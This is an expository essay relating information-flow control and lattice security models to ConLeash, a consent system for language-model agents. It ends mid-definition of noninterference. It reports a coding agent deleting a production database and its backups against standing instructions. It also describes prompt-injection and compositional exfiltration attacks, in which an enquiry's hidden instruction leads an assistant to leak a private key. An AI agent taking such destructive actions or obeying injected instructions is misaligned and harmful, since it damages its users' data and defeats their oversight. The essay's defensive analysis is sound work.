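# Information-flow control and capability-based security as precedents for authorizing program actions by subsumption

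## What does it mean to authorize an action by subsumption?

Authorization is a computer system's decision whether to allow an action that a program requests, such as opening a file or sending a message. The system authorizes an action by subsumption when it allows the action because it falls within something already approved. For example, a user who has approved reading everything in a folder has also approved reading each file in it, so the system need not ask again. The idea has become more important with software agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that compares each of an agent's actions with the scopes its user has granted.

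Computer scientists developed two bodies of work on the same problem decades earlier. Information-flow control enforces rules on where data, and anything derived from it, may travel. Capability-based security makes a program act through unforgeable references, each of which names an object and carries the right to use it. Li and colleagues cite none of the classic papers on either, so these are precedents only in the sense that they addressed the same problem earlier.

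### Who may do what to which object

The basic vocabulary comes from work on shared computers in the early 1970s. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) describes a system as a set of objects that need protection, a set of domains that have access to them, and a table, called the access matrix, with a row for each domain and a column for each object. Each cell lists the kinds of access the domain has to the object. In Lampson's worked example, one domain owns a file, can read and write it, and has given two other domains the right to read it. Later authors mostly use the term "subject" instead of "domain". A subject is an active entity, typically a running program, that asks for access to an object. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* writes the matrix as a function *ops(s, o)*, which returns the set of operations that subject *s* may perform on object *o*.

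*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) distinguishes users, who are human beings, from subjects, which are programs running on a user's behalf. One user may have several subjects with different rights, so a software agent working for an employee need not have all of the employee's rights.

Suppose that an employee asks such an assistant to answer a customer's enquiry about a product, a scenario close to the one Li and colleagues use. The assistant has a search tool, a file reader and an email tool. The brochure and the price list that it needs are in the folder /project/sales/. Elsewhere on the machine, under /home/, lies a private key, a secret file that lets its holder log in to the company's servers. The email tool can reach colleagues and outsiders alike. A fragment of a sensible access matrix would look like this:

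| Subject | Brochure | Price list | Private key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | read | read | none |
| Employee's text editor | read, write | read, write | none |
| Login program | none | none | read |

A table of permissions has no effect unless something enforces it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a reference monitor, a component that every access must pass through and that enforces the authorization decision. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson shows that the HIS 635, a commercial system of the time, did not meet these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but for input and output the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off. The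 operating system could not qualify as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives a principle for filling in the cells of the matrix, least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." This mainly limits the damage from an accident or an error. Two of the paper's other principles apply directly to stored approvals. The first is that access should depend on permission rather than the absence of a prohibition, so that an unforeseen case ends in a refusal, which somebody will notice. The second is that the system must check every access, which makes Saltzer and Schroeder wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. They use "authorize" to mean granting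 access in the first place. In this report, it means deciding on a later request, and that decision has to be faithful to the original grant.

### Why permission for a whole tool is too coarse

Agents usually reach their tools through a standard interface, most prominently the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A host application, such as a code editor, deals with the user; a client issues the agent's calls; servers supply the tools. The specification requires users to understand and explicitly consent to all data access and operations. According to Li and colleagues, however, the protocol has no way to enforce this or to tie a user's consent to particular arguments of a call. Each host has to devise its own prompts.

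Many hosts authorize an action based on the name of the tool. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and users could not grant it in advance. Michael and Roesner also cite earlier research in which users overwhelmed by requests granted more than they should have.

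In the customer's case, the employee sees a request to read the brochure with the file reader and chooses to always allow it. The next call to the file reader is for the private key. Both calls carry the same tool name, so both pass. Even if the reference monitor is tamper-proof and runs on every call, it fails here because it checks the tool but not the file. In effect, the matrix has a single column for "file reader" when it should have separate columns for the brochure and the key. Limiting the rule to a project may not help. Li and colleagues point out that in some hosts, the directory attached to an "always allow" rule determines when the rule is active, not which files the tool can access. In such a host, a search tool approved for work in /project/sales/ can still search /home/.

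An assistant might open the key by mistake or because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in data that a language model reads and may follow. The customer's enquiry comes from a stranger and could include a line asking for the key as an attachment. Agents, as Michael and Roesner put it, "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". Telling the model what not to do is weak protection even without an attacker. Li and colleagues recount how a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, although its standing instructions prohibited destructive operations.

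Because asking the employee about every call is exhausting and asking only once per tool is reckless, the employee needs to be able to approve something in between, such as "read anything in /project/sales/". The system then needs a way to compare each call with that approval to determine whether it is covered.

### Orders and lattices

The comparison is a partial order, written *a* ⊑ *b* when *a* is below *b* or equal to it. This means that *a* ⊑ *a* for every element (reflexivity), that *a* ⊑ *b* and *b* ⊑ *c* together imply *a* ⊑ *c* (transitivity), and that *a* ⊑ *b* and *b* ⊑ *a* together imply *a* = *b* (antisymmetry). Two elements may be incomparable, with neither *a* ⊑ *b* nor *b* ⊑ *a*. For example, files and folders are partially ordered if *a* ⊑ *b* means that *a* is *b* or lies somewhere inside it. Then /project/sales/ ⊑ /project/, while /project/sales/ and /home/ are incomparable.

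The join of two elements is their least upper bound, the lowest element that is above both. For /project/sales/ and /project/support/ the join is /project/. The root folder is also above both, but it is higher than /project/. The meet is the greatest lower bound, the highest element below both, so the meet of /project/ and /project/sales/ is /project/sales/. A lattice is a partial order in which every two elements have a join and a meet. Folders are not quite a lattice, because no folder lies inside both /project/sales/ and /home/, so those two have no meet. Adding an empty scope, "nowhere", below all the others gives such pairs a meet.

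Sets of effects, ordered by inclusion, form a lattice. The set {read} is below {read, write}, while {read} and {write} are incomparable. Their join is the union {read, write}, and their meet is the empty set. Sandhu warns that a selection of elements from a lattice need not be a lattice. Suppose a designer offers only the choices {read}, {write}, {read, write, delete} and {read, write, execute}. The first two have two upper bounds, neither below the other, so they have no join. A user who wants to read and write must also accept either deletion or execution. Sandhu adds that one can always extend a partial order to a lattice by adding elements.

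An action has more than one aspect, and the product order combines them. Describe an action by a pair of a folder *f* and a set of effects *E*, and compare pairs component by component:

(*f*, *E*) ⊑ (*f*′, *E*′) exactly when *f* ⊑ *f*′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′.

The pair (/project/sales/, {read}) is below (/project/, {read, write}) because it is narrower in both place and effects. But (/project/, {read}) and (/project/sales/, {read, write}) are incomparable, because the first is wider in place and the second is wider in effects. The product of two lattices is also a lattice, with joins and meets taken separately in each component. ConLeash uses this construction with four components.

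The join of two permissions in a product is the narrowest single description that covers both, but it can allow much more than the two permissions do together. For example, the join of permission to read in /project/sales/ and permission to write in /project/support/ is (/project/, {read, write}). This also covers writing in /project/sales/, reading in /project/support/, and doing either in every other folder of the project, none of which anyone had agreed to.

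A set is downward closed if it contains everything below each of its elements. For example, the set made up of {read, write}, {read}, {write} and the empty set is downward closed. Without {write}, it would not be, because {write} lies below {read, write}.

### What one approval covers

Each description stands for a set of concrete actions. The pair (/project/sales/, {read}) stands for every action that only reads, and only within that folder. One description subsumes another when its set of actions contains the other's. The order ⊑ is useful for authorization only if it matches this containment.

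Approving a description *d*′ permits every action that fits it. If *d* ⊑ *d*′ guarantees that every action fitting *d* also fits *d*′, then approving *d*′ also approves *d* and every other description below *d*′. When the user has given several approvals, the permitted descriptions are those below at least one of them, and they form a downward closed set. To decide on a new request, the system looks for a single approval above it.

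Suppose the employee approves (/project/sales/, {read}). A request to read the brochure is below the approval in both components, so it goes ahead. A request to read the private key fails because the key is outside the approved folder, and a request to delete the brochure fails because delete is not an approved effect. Recipients are ordered in the same way. "Colleagues" and "outsiders" both lie below "anyone", but neither lies below the other, so approval to write to colleagues does not extend to the customer, who is an outsider.

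This is very different from looking up a cell in a matrix. The approval covers files that did not exist when the employee gave it, which is convenient when the sales team adds a new brochure but risky when somebody copies the payroll into the sales folder. If the employee approves /project/sales/ but forbids /project/sales/contracts/, the permitted set is no longer downward closed, and finding a broader approval is not enough to authorize a request.

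The argument also depends on accurate descriptions of the actions. The path /project/sales/../../home/ begins with the name of the approved folder, but each ".." means "one folder up", so the path leads to /home/. A system that compares only the opening characters would place this path below the approval in the order, and the order would then not be a reliable guide to what the program can reach.

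### An order on permissions and an order on labels

An order on permissions can determine whether the assistant may open the price list, but not what may happen to the prices afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a system that keeps some control over data after releasing it as "putting strings on information." Their example is a person who shows income figures to a tax adviser but does not want the adviser to pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists.

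An ordinary access matrix controls which files a process may read and write, but not what data the process copies between them. In an example from *Access Control Fundamentals*, one process may read a file that holds a private key and write to a second file. Another process may read the second file but has no right to the key file. If the first process is malicious, it can copy the key into the second file, where the other process can read it, and the matrix permits every access involved.

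Rules about where data may go need an order on labels, the security classes that a system attaches to data or processes. The smallest interesting case in Sandhu has two labels, low and high. Information may flow within each class and from low to high, but not from high to low. Denning's lattice model of the 1970s generalizes this case. It uses the same mathematics as the previous pages, with joins and often products, so the order on labels is easy to confuse with the order on permissions. A higher element in the order on permissions allows more, and an approval covers the actions beneath it, whereas a higher label is more restricted, so data may move up to it but not back down.

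Suppose the company labels the price list "internal", which ranks above "public", and outsiders may receive only public data. The employee has approved emails to anyone, which includes the customer, so the approval covers a message to the customer with or without the price list attached. But attaching the price list would send internal data to an outsider, which the order on labels forbids.

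## How did lattices enter computer security?

The order on labels comes from the way governments classify documents. A military label combines a level with a set of categories. The levels, in rising order, are unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. Each category stands for a project or a kind of material, and the categories limit a document to people who need it for their work. A person's clearance has the same form. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set of categories contains all of the other's. In an example from Sandhu, (top secret, {A}) dominates (secret, {A}) but is incomparable with (secret, {B}), so someone with a top-secret clearance for only one project cannot read another project's secret documents.

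Dominance is therefore a product order. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of the late 1960s, used labels of this type. Two researchers at the MITRE Corporation later worked out what it means for a running computer to respect such labels, and in 1976 Denning observed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* that the labels form a lattice.

### A theorem about labels

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, describe a computer's state partly by a list of pairs, each a subject and an object it currently has access to. A state is secure if, in every pair, the subject's clearance dominates the object's classification. They prove, as their Basic Security Theorem, that a system stays secure, whatever its access matrix contains, if it starts in a secure state, never changes a clearance or classification, and adds only pairs that meet this condition. The proof is by induction.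 At each step, the old pairs still meet the condition because their clearances and classifications are the same, and the new pairs meet it by assumption.

The theorem guarantees less than its name suggests, because it ties each access to the current labels without ensuring that those labels describe what the files contain. In a revised version, the system may also raise a subject's clearance or lower an object's classification as it runs, since either change only makes the condition easier to meet. A system that declassified every file on request would therefore count as secure.

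Bell and LaPadula point out that a rule about reading does not by itself keep subjects from reading material above their clearance. Suppose a subject may append to a file and adds information more highly classified than the file itself. Another subject, whose clearance matches the file's label, can then read that information. Preventing this also requires a rule about writing.

### No reading up, no writing down

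The model that now bears Bell and LaPadula's names has two rules. If λ(*s*) is the label of a subject and λ(*o*) that of an object, and ⊑ means "is dominated by or equal to", then

- *s* may read *o* only if λ(*o*) ⊑ λ(*s*);
- *s* may write to *o* only if λ(*s*) ⊑ λ(*o*).

These rules are called the simple security property and the star property. Both are necessary but not sufficient, because the access matrix must also permit the access. A file's owner can usually change the matrix but not the labels, which is why the literature calls controls based on labels mandatory.

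Sandhu uses an example to show what the star property is for. Tom wants Dick, but not Harry, to read his confidential file. Dick is trustworthy, but he uses a text editor that Harry gave him. Besides editing, the program secretly copies Tom's file into a new one and gives Harry the right to read the copy. It is a Trojan Horse, a program that does its advertised job but also abuses the rights of whoever runs it. The access matrix permits every step, as it did with the copied private key.

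Now suppose Tom and Dick have secret clearances, Harry has none, and Tom's file is secret. If Dick runs the editor at the secret level, it can read the file, but it can write only to objects labelled secret or above, which Harry cannot read. If he runs it at the unclassified level, it can write to objects Harry can read, but it cannot open Tom's file. The rules work without anyone inspecting the editor or discovering its purpose. They would not help if Harry also had a secret clearance, because they control only flows between classes.

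The star property applies to programs, not people. An organization trusts a cleared employee to keep secrets out of an unclassified memo, which the employee can write by logging in at the unclassified level. The property restricts the sales assistant as it does the editor. If the assistant runs at the level "internal", it can read the price list but cannot send the customer even a greeting. To answer the customer, it must run at "public", where it cannot read the prices. A hidden instruction in the customer's enquiry could not lift either restriction, though the employee may find the protection very inconvenient.

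The third volume of *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) soon added an exception to the star property for trustworthy subjects, provided they have been shown not to cause the leaks the property is meant to prevent. It also gives each subject a current security level. Objects the subject only reads must be at or below that level, and objects it only appends to must be at or above it. When the subject asks to open another object, the system then compares one pair of labels instead of checking every object the subject already has open.

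The rules do not cover every way of sending a message. In Sandhu's example, a secret program takes up a large part of the computer's memory, and an unclassified program detects this when its own request for memory fails. Without countermeasures, such covert channels can carry several million bits per second. Sandhu treats them as an engineering problem outside the lattice models.

### Biba's rules for integrity

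The star property lets an unclassified program write to a secret file, and so damage it. Some systems therefore allow a subject to write only at its own level. Biba addressed the wider problem of keeping unreliable information out of reliable objects. His labels rank integrity, with the most trustworthy data at the top, and his rules reverse the earlier ones. A subject may read only objects whose integrity is at least as high as its own, and may write only to objects whose integrity is no higher.

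The assistant has to read an enquiry from a stranger, so under Biba's rules it must run at low integrity. It can then draft a reply but cannot alter the price list.

Sandhu argues that the Bell-LaPadula and Biba models are not fundamentally different. In both, information moves in one direction through a lattice, and which end is the top is a matter of convention. If low integrity is placed at the top, Biba's rules become those of Bell and LaPadula. A designer must not use a single label for both secrecy and integrity, because secrecy would let data move only up and integrity would let them move only down, so no data could leave their class. Two independent labels form a product lattice, which *SPA* (2026) still uses for language-model agents. It gives each value a confidentiality label and an integrity label, and labels a combination of values with the join of their confidentiality labels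 and the meet of their integrity labels. Data derived from a secret and a stranger's email therefore have the secret's high confidentiality and the email's low integrity.

### Denning's lattice of flows

Bell and LaPadula started with military labels. Denning asked which properties any sensible policy on information flow must have. Her model consists of

- a set of objects, which can be files, program variables or users;
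- a set of processes, which cause all the flows;
- a set of security classes, one of which belongs to each object;
- a can-flow relation, where *A* → *B* means that information in class *A* may flow into class *B*;
- a class-combining operator, where *A* ⊕ *B* is the class of any result computed from data in *A* and *B*.

If a process computes a value from objects in classes *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ and stores it in an object of class *B*, then *A*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *A*ₙ → *B* must hold. If the receiving object's class is fixed, the system refuses any operation that would break this condition; otherwise, it can raise the class to fit the new contents. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that violates the relation →.

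Denning makes four assumptions about these parts, and argues that each either follows from what a flow is or costs nothing.

The can-flow relation is a partial order. It must be reflexive because a program that copies an object onto itself moves nothing. It must be transitive because, if data may flow from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*, a program can move it from *A* to *C* in two permitted steps, so banning the direct flow would be inconsistent. It is taken to be antisymmetric because, if information may flow both ways between two classes, one of them is unnecessary.

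*The set of classes is finite.* This is true of any practical system. It does not limit the number of objects.

There is a lowest class, from which information may flow anywhere. Constants in a program naturally belong to it. A designer who doesn't need this class can include it and leave it empty.

*The operator ⊕ gives the least upper bound.* The first part of this assumption is that *A* → *A* ⊕ *B*. If a policy let a program store *a* + *b* in *c* but not *a* alone, the program could set *b* to zero and store *a* in *c* anyway. The second part is that if *A* → *C* and *B* → *C*, then *A* ⊕ *B* → *C*. A program may copy *a* into one object of class *C* and *b* into another, then multiply the two and store the product in a third object of the same class. Each step is legal, so data derived from both *a* and *b* can reach *C*, and the relation has to reflect this. *Examples of Lattices in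 Computer Security Models*, a note in the US National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, gives preventing overclassification as a practical reason for taking the least of the upper bounds.

These assumptions provide joins, and the meets that a lattice also needs follow from them. The meet of *A* and *B* is the join of all the classes that may flow into both. This join exists because there are finitely many such classes, including at least the lowest class. Each of them may flow into *A*, so their join may too, by the second part of the last assumption, and the same argument applies to *B*. That join is therefore the highest class that may flow into both. The highest class of the lattice is the join of all the classes.

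The lattice simplifies enforcement by replacing many comparisons with one. Information from several objects may flow into *b* exactly when the join of their classes may flow to *b*'s class, and information from *a* may flow into several objects exactly when *a*'s class may flow to the meet of theirs. A compiler can use this to certify a program before it runs. The two rules of Bell and LaPadula also follow. If a process of class *P* reads only from classes with *A* → *P* and writes only to classes with *P* → *B*, then *A* → *B* by transitivity. ADEPT-50 appears to have broken the write rule, because on Denning's reading of its published description, a process with top-secret clearance could write to an existing file of a lower class.

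### A join and a forbidden flow

Suppose the sales company uses the levels public, internal and confidential, and the categories "sales" and "staff". The price list has the label (internal, {sales}), and a table of salaries has the label (confidential, {staff}). The employee asks the assistant for a report on how much of each price goes on wages, which draws on both files. The label of the report is their join:

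(internal, {sales}) ⊕ (confidential, {staff}) = (confidential, {sales, staff}).

The level is the higher of the two, and the set of categories is the union. A sales manager with the clearance (confidential, {sales}) asks for a copy. Her level is high enough, but her clearance lacks the category "staff", so

(confidential, {sales, staff}) ↛ (confidential, {sales}),

and the system must refuse. She may still have the price list, whose label her clearance dominates. The refusal does not depend on how much of the salary table survives in the report. Even a single average would carry the full label.

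### Policies that are not lattices

Some reasonable policies do not meet Denning's conditions. Sandhu's simplest example is a set of isolated classes, in which information may never leave its class. A firm might want this for its clients' files. The policy has no lowest class and no label for a document that combines two clients' data. Adding a public class below all the others and a "system high" class above them turns it into a lattice, in which any mixture of two clients' data is labeled system high. Administrators and auditors, who need information about the whole system, can use the system high class. But Sandhu also suggests that a partial order may sometimes be more appropriate than a full lattice.

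Denning, Denning and Graham (1976), in *On the Derivation of Lattice Structured Information Flow Policies*, prove that any finite, reflexive and transitive policy can be turned into a lattice without changing the flows allowed between its original classes. They replace each class *x* with the set *f*(*x*) of all classes that may flow into it. Then *x* may flow into *y* (written *x* → *y*) exactly when *f*(*x*) ⊆ *f*(*y*). If *x* → *y*, then by transitivity anything that may flow into *x* may also flow into *y*, so *f*(*x*) ⊆ *f*(*y*). Conversely, *x* belongs to *f*(*x*) by reflexivity, so if *f*(*x*) ⊆ *f*(*y*), then *x* → *y*. Classes that may flow into each other receive the same set and merge. The construction then adds the empty set, the set of all classes, and any other sets needed for joins. In a worked example with ten classes, three merge into one, and four extra sets complete the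 lattice.

Sandhu describes a policy that breaks the conditions of Denning and colleagues, who had known of none. An organization may want secret information to reach the public only through a program that removes the sensitive parts. Information may then flow from secret to the program and from the program to public, but not directly from secret to public, so the flow relation is not transitive. Designers usually treat such cases as exceptions to the lattice.

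Lattices can also provide far more labels than a system needs. Sandhu reports a lattice that Smith based on common military practice, which used 21 of the 1,024 labels (4 × 2⁸) that four levels and eight categories allow. Apart from the highest label, none combined more than three categories, and labels below secret had no categories. The 21 labels form a lattice by themselves. Lipner's design for commercial data processing, with levels and categories for both confidentiality and integrity, used nine of 192 possible labels. It also needed an exception that let system-control programs write down to lower labels.

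### When reading one file closes another

In the policies so far, a user's clearance does not depend on what the user has read. Brewer and Nash identified a commercial policy, the Chinese Wall, in which reading one company's information restricts what the user may read next. A consultant who has seen one bank's confidential information must not see a competing bank's, but may still work for an oil company. At first the consultant may choose any company, and each choice rules out that company's competitors.

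Sandhu expresses this policy as a lattice. A label has one position for each group of competitors, and each position either names a company or is empty. With two banks and two oil companies, [1, –] marks data from the first bank, and [1, 2] marks data from the first bank and the second oil company. The join of two labels names every company that either label names. If the labels name different companies in the same position, their join is instead system high, a label that no user has clearance for.

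A new consultant's clearance is [–, –]. Reading a file from the first bank raises it to [1, –], and reading one from the second oil company raises it to [1, 2]. Reading a file from the second bank would then raise it to system high, so the system refuses the request. The same request from a consultant with no banking clients would succeed. The programs a consultant runs have fixed labels and obey Bell and LaPadula's rules, which prevents them from copying the first bank's data into a file that a consultant to the second bank might read.

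The policy shows that a fixed lattice can support decisions that depend on history, as long as the system records what each user has read. The system must keep this record for each person, not each account, because a consultant with two accounts could otherwise use one for each bank.

### Comparing the ends of a flow and comparing two flows

ConLeash compares actions by an order that Li and colleagues call a risk lattice, which has much in common with these lattices. It is a product order with four components: where a request takes data from (its input location), where it sends the data (its output location), the sensitivity of the data and the effects. Effects, like military categories, are sets ordered by inclusion.

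The values of the sensitivity component, which Li and colleagues call taint, are also sets, made up of the markers "tainted" and "untainted". Neither {untainted} nor {tainted} contains the other, whereas low and high are ordered, so under a literal reading, permission to handle sensitive data does not cover harmless data.

The locations are further from Denning's model. Places on the user's machine form one chain, network addresses form another, and the language model's own context stands apart. In the order as published, no location lies above all three groups. The groups are like Sandhu's isolated classes, and the "risk lattice" is only a partial order. The missing joins don't affect the test for subsumption, but they matter when a system tries to merge approvals from different groups into one, because no location covers both. Adding a location "anywhere" would supply the joins, but it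 would also let users approve everything.

A larger difference is that Denning's relation compares the two ends of a single flow, such as the price list and the customer, whereas the risk lattice compares a whole request with another flow that the user has already approved or forbidden. In Denning's model, the two labels and the relation are enough to determine whether a flow is legal. In the risk lattice, sending a local file to the internet is riskier than reading it, but that alone does not make it illegal. Two users with the same lattice can have opposite policies because they choose different points to approve or forbid. Li and colleagues call these "anchor points in the lattice that define the shape of the user's consent."

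People also make choices in Denning's model, but earlier, when they set up the classes and label the objects. The system can then enforce those choices on every program, whatever its user later clicks. The closest equivalent in ConLeash is the set of prohibitions that a user can define, which no later approval can override.

Approvals also need not meet Denning's consistency requirement. A ConLeash user can let the assistant read local files into its context and send material from its context to the internet without approving a direct transfer from a local file to the internet. Under a can-flow relation, the first two permissions would imply the third.

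## Why are individually approved actions not safe together?

Suppose the employee has given the sales assistant two approvals. It may read any file on her computer into its context, the text that the language model works from, and it may send material from its context to the internet. The first approval spares her a prompt for every document, and the second lets the assistant answer customers. ConLeash stores each such decision as a consent rule. The rule contains a flow summary, which gives an action's input location, output location, taint and effects. Leaving out taint for the moment, her two rules are

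- allow ⟨local, context, {read}⟩;
- allow ⟨context, internet, {write}⟩.

A customer's enquiry contains a hidden instruction to send the private key. The assistant opens the key file, which the first rule covers because the file is local and its contents go into the context. The assistant then pastes the key into an email to the customer, which the second rule covers because the text comes from the context and goes to the internet. The reference monitor checks both calls correctly, but together they leak the key.

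If the assistant had attached the key file directly to an email, the flow summary would have been ⟨local, internet, {write}⟩. Neither rule covers that flow, because "local" and "context" are incomparable in ConLeash's order, so the system would have asked the employee first. The two calls together produce a flow that she never approved. Li and colleagues call this compositional exfiltration. In their version, an agent reads sensitive data, compresses it to disguise it, and sends it out with a general-purpose network tool.

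### When secure steps make a secure sequence

In Denning's lattice model, a sequence of operations is secure whenever each operation in it is secure, because the can-flow relation is transitive. If two permitted steps take data from *a* to *c* by way of *b*, the policy also permits a direct flow from *a* to *c*. Repeating the argument for each additional step extends the result to sequences of any length.

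The argument requires transitivity, but a user's approvals need not be transitive. Checking each step against the employee's approvals therefore guarantees that she approved each step, but not that she approved their combined effect.

One remedy is to add the missing flow by treating her two approvals as permission to send any local file to the internet, and to warn her of this. But she may only want the assistant to read brochures and send greetings, and many of the combined flows would never occur. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) similarly object in *Security Policies and Security Models* that methods that chain together all potential flows produce many impossible cases that someone must still analyse.

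Another remedy is to take the approvals literally, so that local files may affect the context and the context may affect the internet, but local files may not affect the internet. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, considers policies of this form, where *A* may affect *B* and *B* may affect *C*, but *A* may not affect *C*. If *A* may not affect *C* even through *B*, he finds only one satisfactory interpretation, which is that *B* consists of two isolated parts, one that *A* affects and one that affects *C*. The assistant would need two contexts. The one it uses to write to customers could never receive anything from a local file, so the assistant could send a greeting but not a price stored in such a file.

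Relabelling the locations does not help either. As Rushby notes, any policy based on partially ordered labels is transitive, so any labels that permit the two approved flows also permit the third.

### What the taint label repairs

ConLeash deals with the problem by recording where sensitive data has gone. It marks data from paths that the user has designated as sensitive, and passes the mark on to whatever receives the data. Suppose the employee has designated the key's folder as sensitive, and her two rules cover only untainted data:

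- allow ⟨local, context, {untainted}, {read}⟩;
- allow ⟨context, internet, {untainted}, {write}⟩.

The assistant can still read the brochure without a prompt. The call to read the key has the taint component {tainted}, which is not a subset of {untainted}, so ConLeash asks the employee for approval. Suppose she agrees, perhaps because she thinks the assistant is fixing a login problem. ConLeash runs the call and marks the context as tainted. The email to the customer now has the summary ⟨context, internet, {tainted}, {write}⟩. Her second rule does not cover it, so ConLeash asks again before the key is sent.

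She can also prohibit such flows in advance. Li and colleagues give the example of a rule denying any write of tainted data from a local file to the internet. In their scenario, an agent finds a sensitive file, compresses it and tries to email the archive. The archive inherits the file's taint, so the rule blocks the email without prompting her. But in the published order, this rule does not cover an email whose text comes from the context. She needs a second prohibition, with "context" as the input location, for ConLeash to refuse such an email rather than ask her about it.

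The taint label makes the decision depend on history as well as on the two locations. The same email is allowed before the assistant reads the key but triggers a question afterwards. However, the label is only as accurate as the record of where information has gone, and information can move without anyone copying data.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Denning considers the detection of flows the main difficulty in enforcing security, because a program can cause a flow through an operation it never executes. Her example is the statement

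if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0

Suppose *b* is 1 before the program runs. Afterwards, *b* is 0 if *a* is 0, and 1 otherwise. In the second case the program assigns nothing to *b*, but anyone who reads *b* still learns that *a* is not 0.

An explicit flow to *b* occurs when a program executes an operation that directly transfers information to *b*, such as an assignment. An implicit flow to *b* occurs when a condition determines whether the program executes such an operation. The statement "if *a* = 0 then *b* := *c*" can cause both. When *a* is 0, it copies *c* to *b*, which is an explicit flow. There is also an implicit flow from *a* to *b*, even when *a* is not 0, because the final value of *b* depends on *a*.

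Agents can easily cause implicit flows. Suppose the company keeps a confidential list of customers it considers bad credit risks, and the assistant reads it and sends the standard brochure only to enquirers who are not on it. No email contains any of the list, but an enquirer who knows how the assistant behaves and receives no brochure can infer that the company considers him a bad credit risk.

Denning treats a conditional statement as secure only if the class of its condition may flow to the class of every object that any branch could assign to, and so to the meet of those classes. This applies whichever branch the program takes.

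### The Data Mark Machine

Fenton designed an abstract computer, the Data Mark Machine, that enforces this requirement while a program runs. As Denning describes it, each memory location has a label, and so does the program counter, which records the instruction the machine has reached. The counter's label *P* works as follows:

1. When the program enters a conditional statement, the machine saves *P* and replaces it with *P* ⊕ *C*, where *C* is the class of the condition.
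2. Before it assigns a value computed from *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ to *b*, the machine checks that *A*₁ ⊕ … ⊕ *A*ₙ ⊕ *P* → *B*. If this fails, it skips the assignment.
3. When the program leaves the conditional statement, the machine restores the old *P*.

Suppose *a* is secret and *b* is public in "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0". The constant 0 is harmless, but *P* is secret inside the conditional, so the machine skips the assignment and *b* stays the same whatever *a* is. Fenton proved that this check prevents all implicit flows if the labels of objects are fixed. The machine need not examine the branch the program did not take, because it would have skipped any forbidden assignment there too.

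The result does not hold if the machine raises the label of *b* instead of skipping the assignment. Fenton showed this with a short program in which *a* is secret and the other two variables start out public:

- *b* := false; *c* := false
- if not *a* then *c* := true
- if not *c* then *b* := true

| | If *a* is true | If *a* is false |
|---|---|---|
| After the first line | *b* and *c* are false and public | *b* and *c* are false and public |
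| After the second line | *c* is false and public | *c* is true and secret |
| After the third line | *b* is true and public | *b* is false and public |

In both cases, *b* ends up with the value of *a* and a public label. When *a* is true, the second line does not assign to *c*, so the machine does not raise the label of *c*. But *c* still being false reveals that *a* is true, and the third line transfers this information to *b*.

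Fenton, and separately Gat and Saal, proposed that when the program leaves a conditional, the machine should restore the earlier value and label of any object whose label rose inside it. In the example, *c* would become false and public again. Denning instead proposed that a compiler identify the objects a conditional could assign to and add instructions that raise their labels whether or not the assignment happens. That requires knowing what the program might have done, which a record of its actual operations does not show.

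A rule against ever lowering labels does not prevent this leak. Denning found it in ADEPT-50, which had such a rule. If one process runs the first half of the program and another runs the second half, the second does not inherit the first one's label. It reads *c*, which is unchanged and public, and the same information leaks.

### Certifying a program before it runs

In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977), the compiler checks the entire program before it runs. The programmer declares a fixed label for every variable and file. For an assignment, the compiler takes the join of the labels on the right-hand side and checks that it may flow to the label on the left. For a conditional or a loop, it takes the meet of the labels of everything that could change inside, and checks that the label of the condition may flow to it. A sequence of statements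 needs no further check, because the flow relation is transitive.

One of their example programs reads a series of yes-or-no flags from a public file and a series of numbers from a secret one. Whenever a flag is true, the program adds 1 to a public counter and adds the number to a secret total. The compiler accepts this part because the flag is public and so is the meet (greatest lower bound) of the counter's and total's labels. If the flags were secret, the compiler would reject it, since the counter would reveal how many of them were true.

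Denning and Denning prove by induction on the structure of a program that the compiler certifies only secure programs. It also rejects some that are harmless. A procedure that determined exactly whether a program can cause a forbidden flow would have to decide, for a statement like "if *f*(*x*) halts then *y* := 0", whether *f*(*x*) halts. No general procedure can do this. The compiler therefore looks at the flows written into the program, whether or not they can happen. It would reject

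if *x* = 0 then if *x* ≠ 0 then *y* := *z*

when *z* may not flow to *y*, even though the program can never reach the assignment.

Certifying a program before it runs prevents a leak that run-time checks can create. Denning describes a program that reads a secret number *x* and deliberately attempts *x* forbidden operations. The system stops them all, but anyone who can read its record of aborted operations can count them and learn *x*.

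Errors can cause leaks even in a program that passes the basic checks. In an example from Denning and Denning, a program repeatedly adds a secret number *x* to a total and, after each addition, writes the number of additions so far to a public file. The program stops when the total exceeds the largest number the computer can store. Dividing that largest number by the last count gives an approximation of *x*. Denning and Denning propose disabling such interruptions unless the program states how it handles them, so that the compiler can check the resulting flows. The method does not cover signals such as running time or power consumption.

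The sales assistant has no comparable text for a compiler to examine. Its next call depends on how the language model responds to everything in its context, and nobody can tell by inspecting the model which calls it would have made with a different credit list.

### Noninterference

Labels and checks are means of enforcing security. Goguen and Meseguer define the goal by what an observer can find out. They represent a system as a state machine. Users issue commands, which change the state, and each user receives an output that depends on the state. Let *w* be a sequence of commands by various users, and let out(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees after it. Let purge(*G*, *w*) be the sequence that remains after deleting every command issued by a member of the group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with another group *G*′ if

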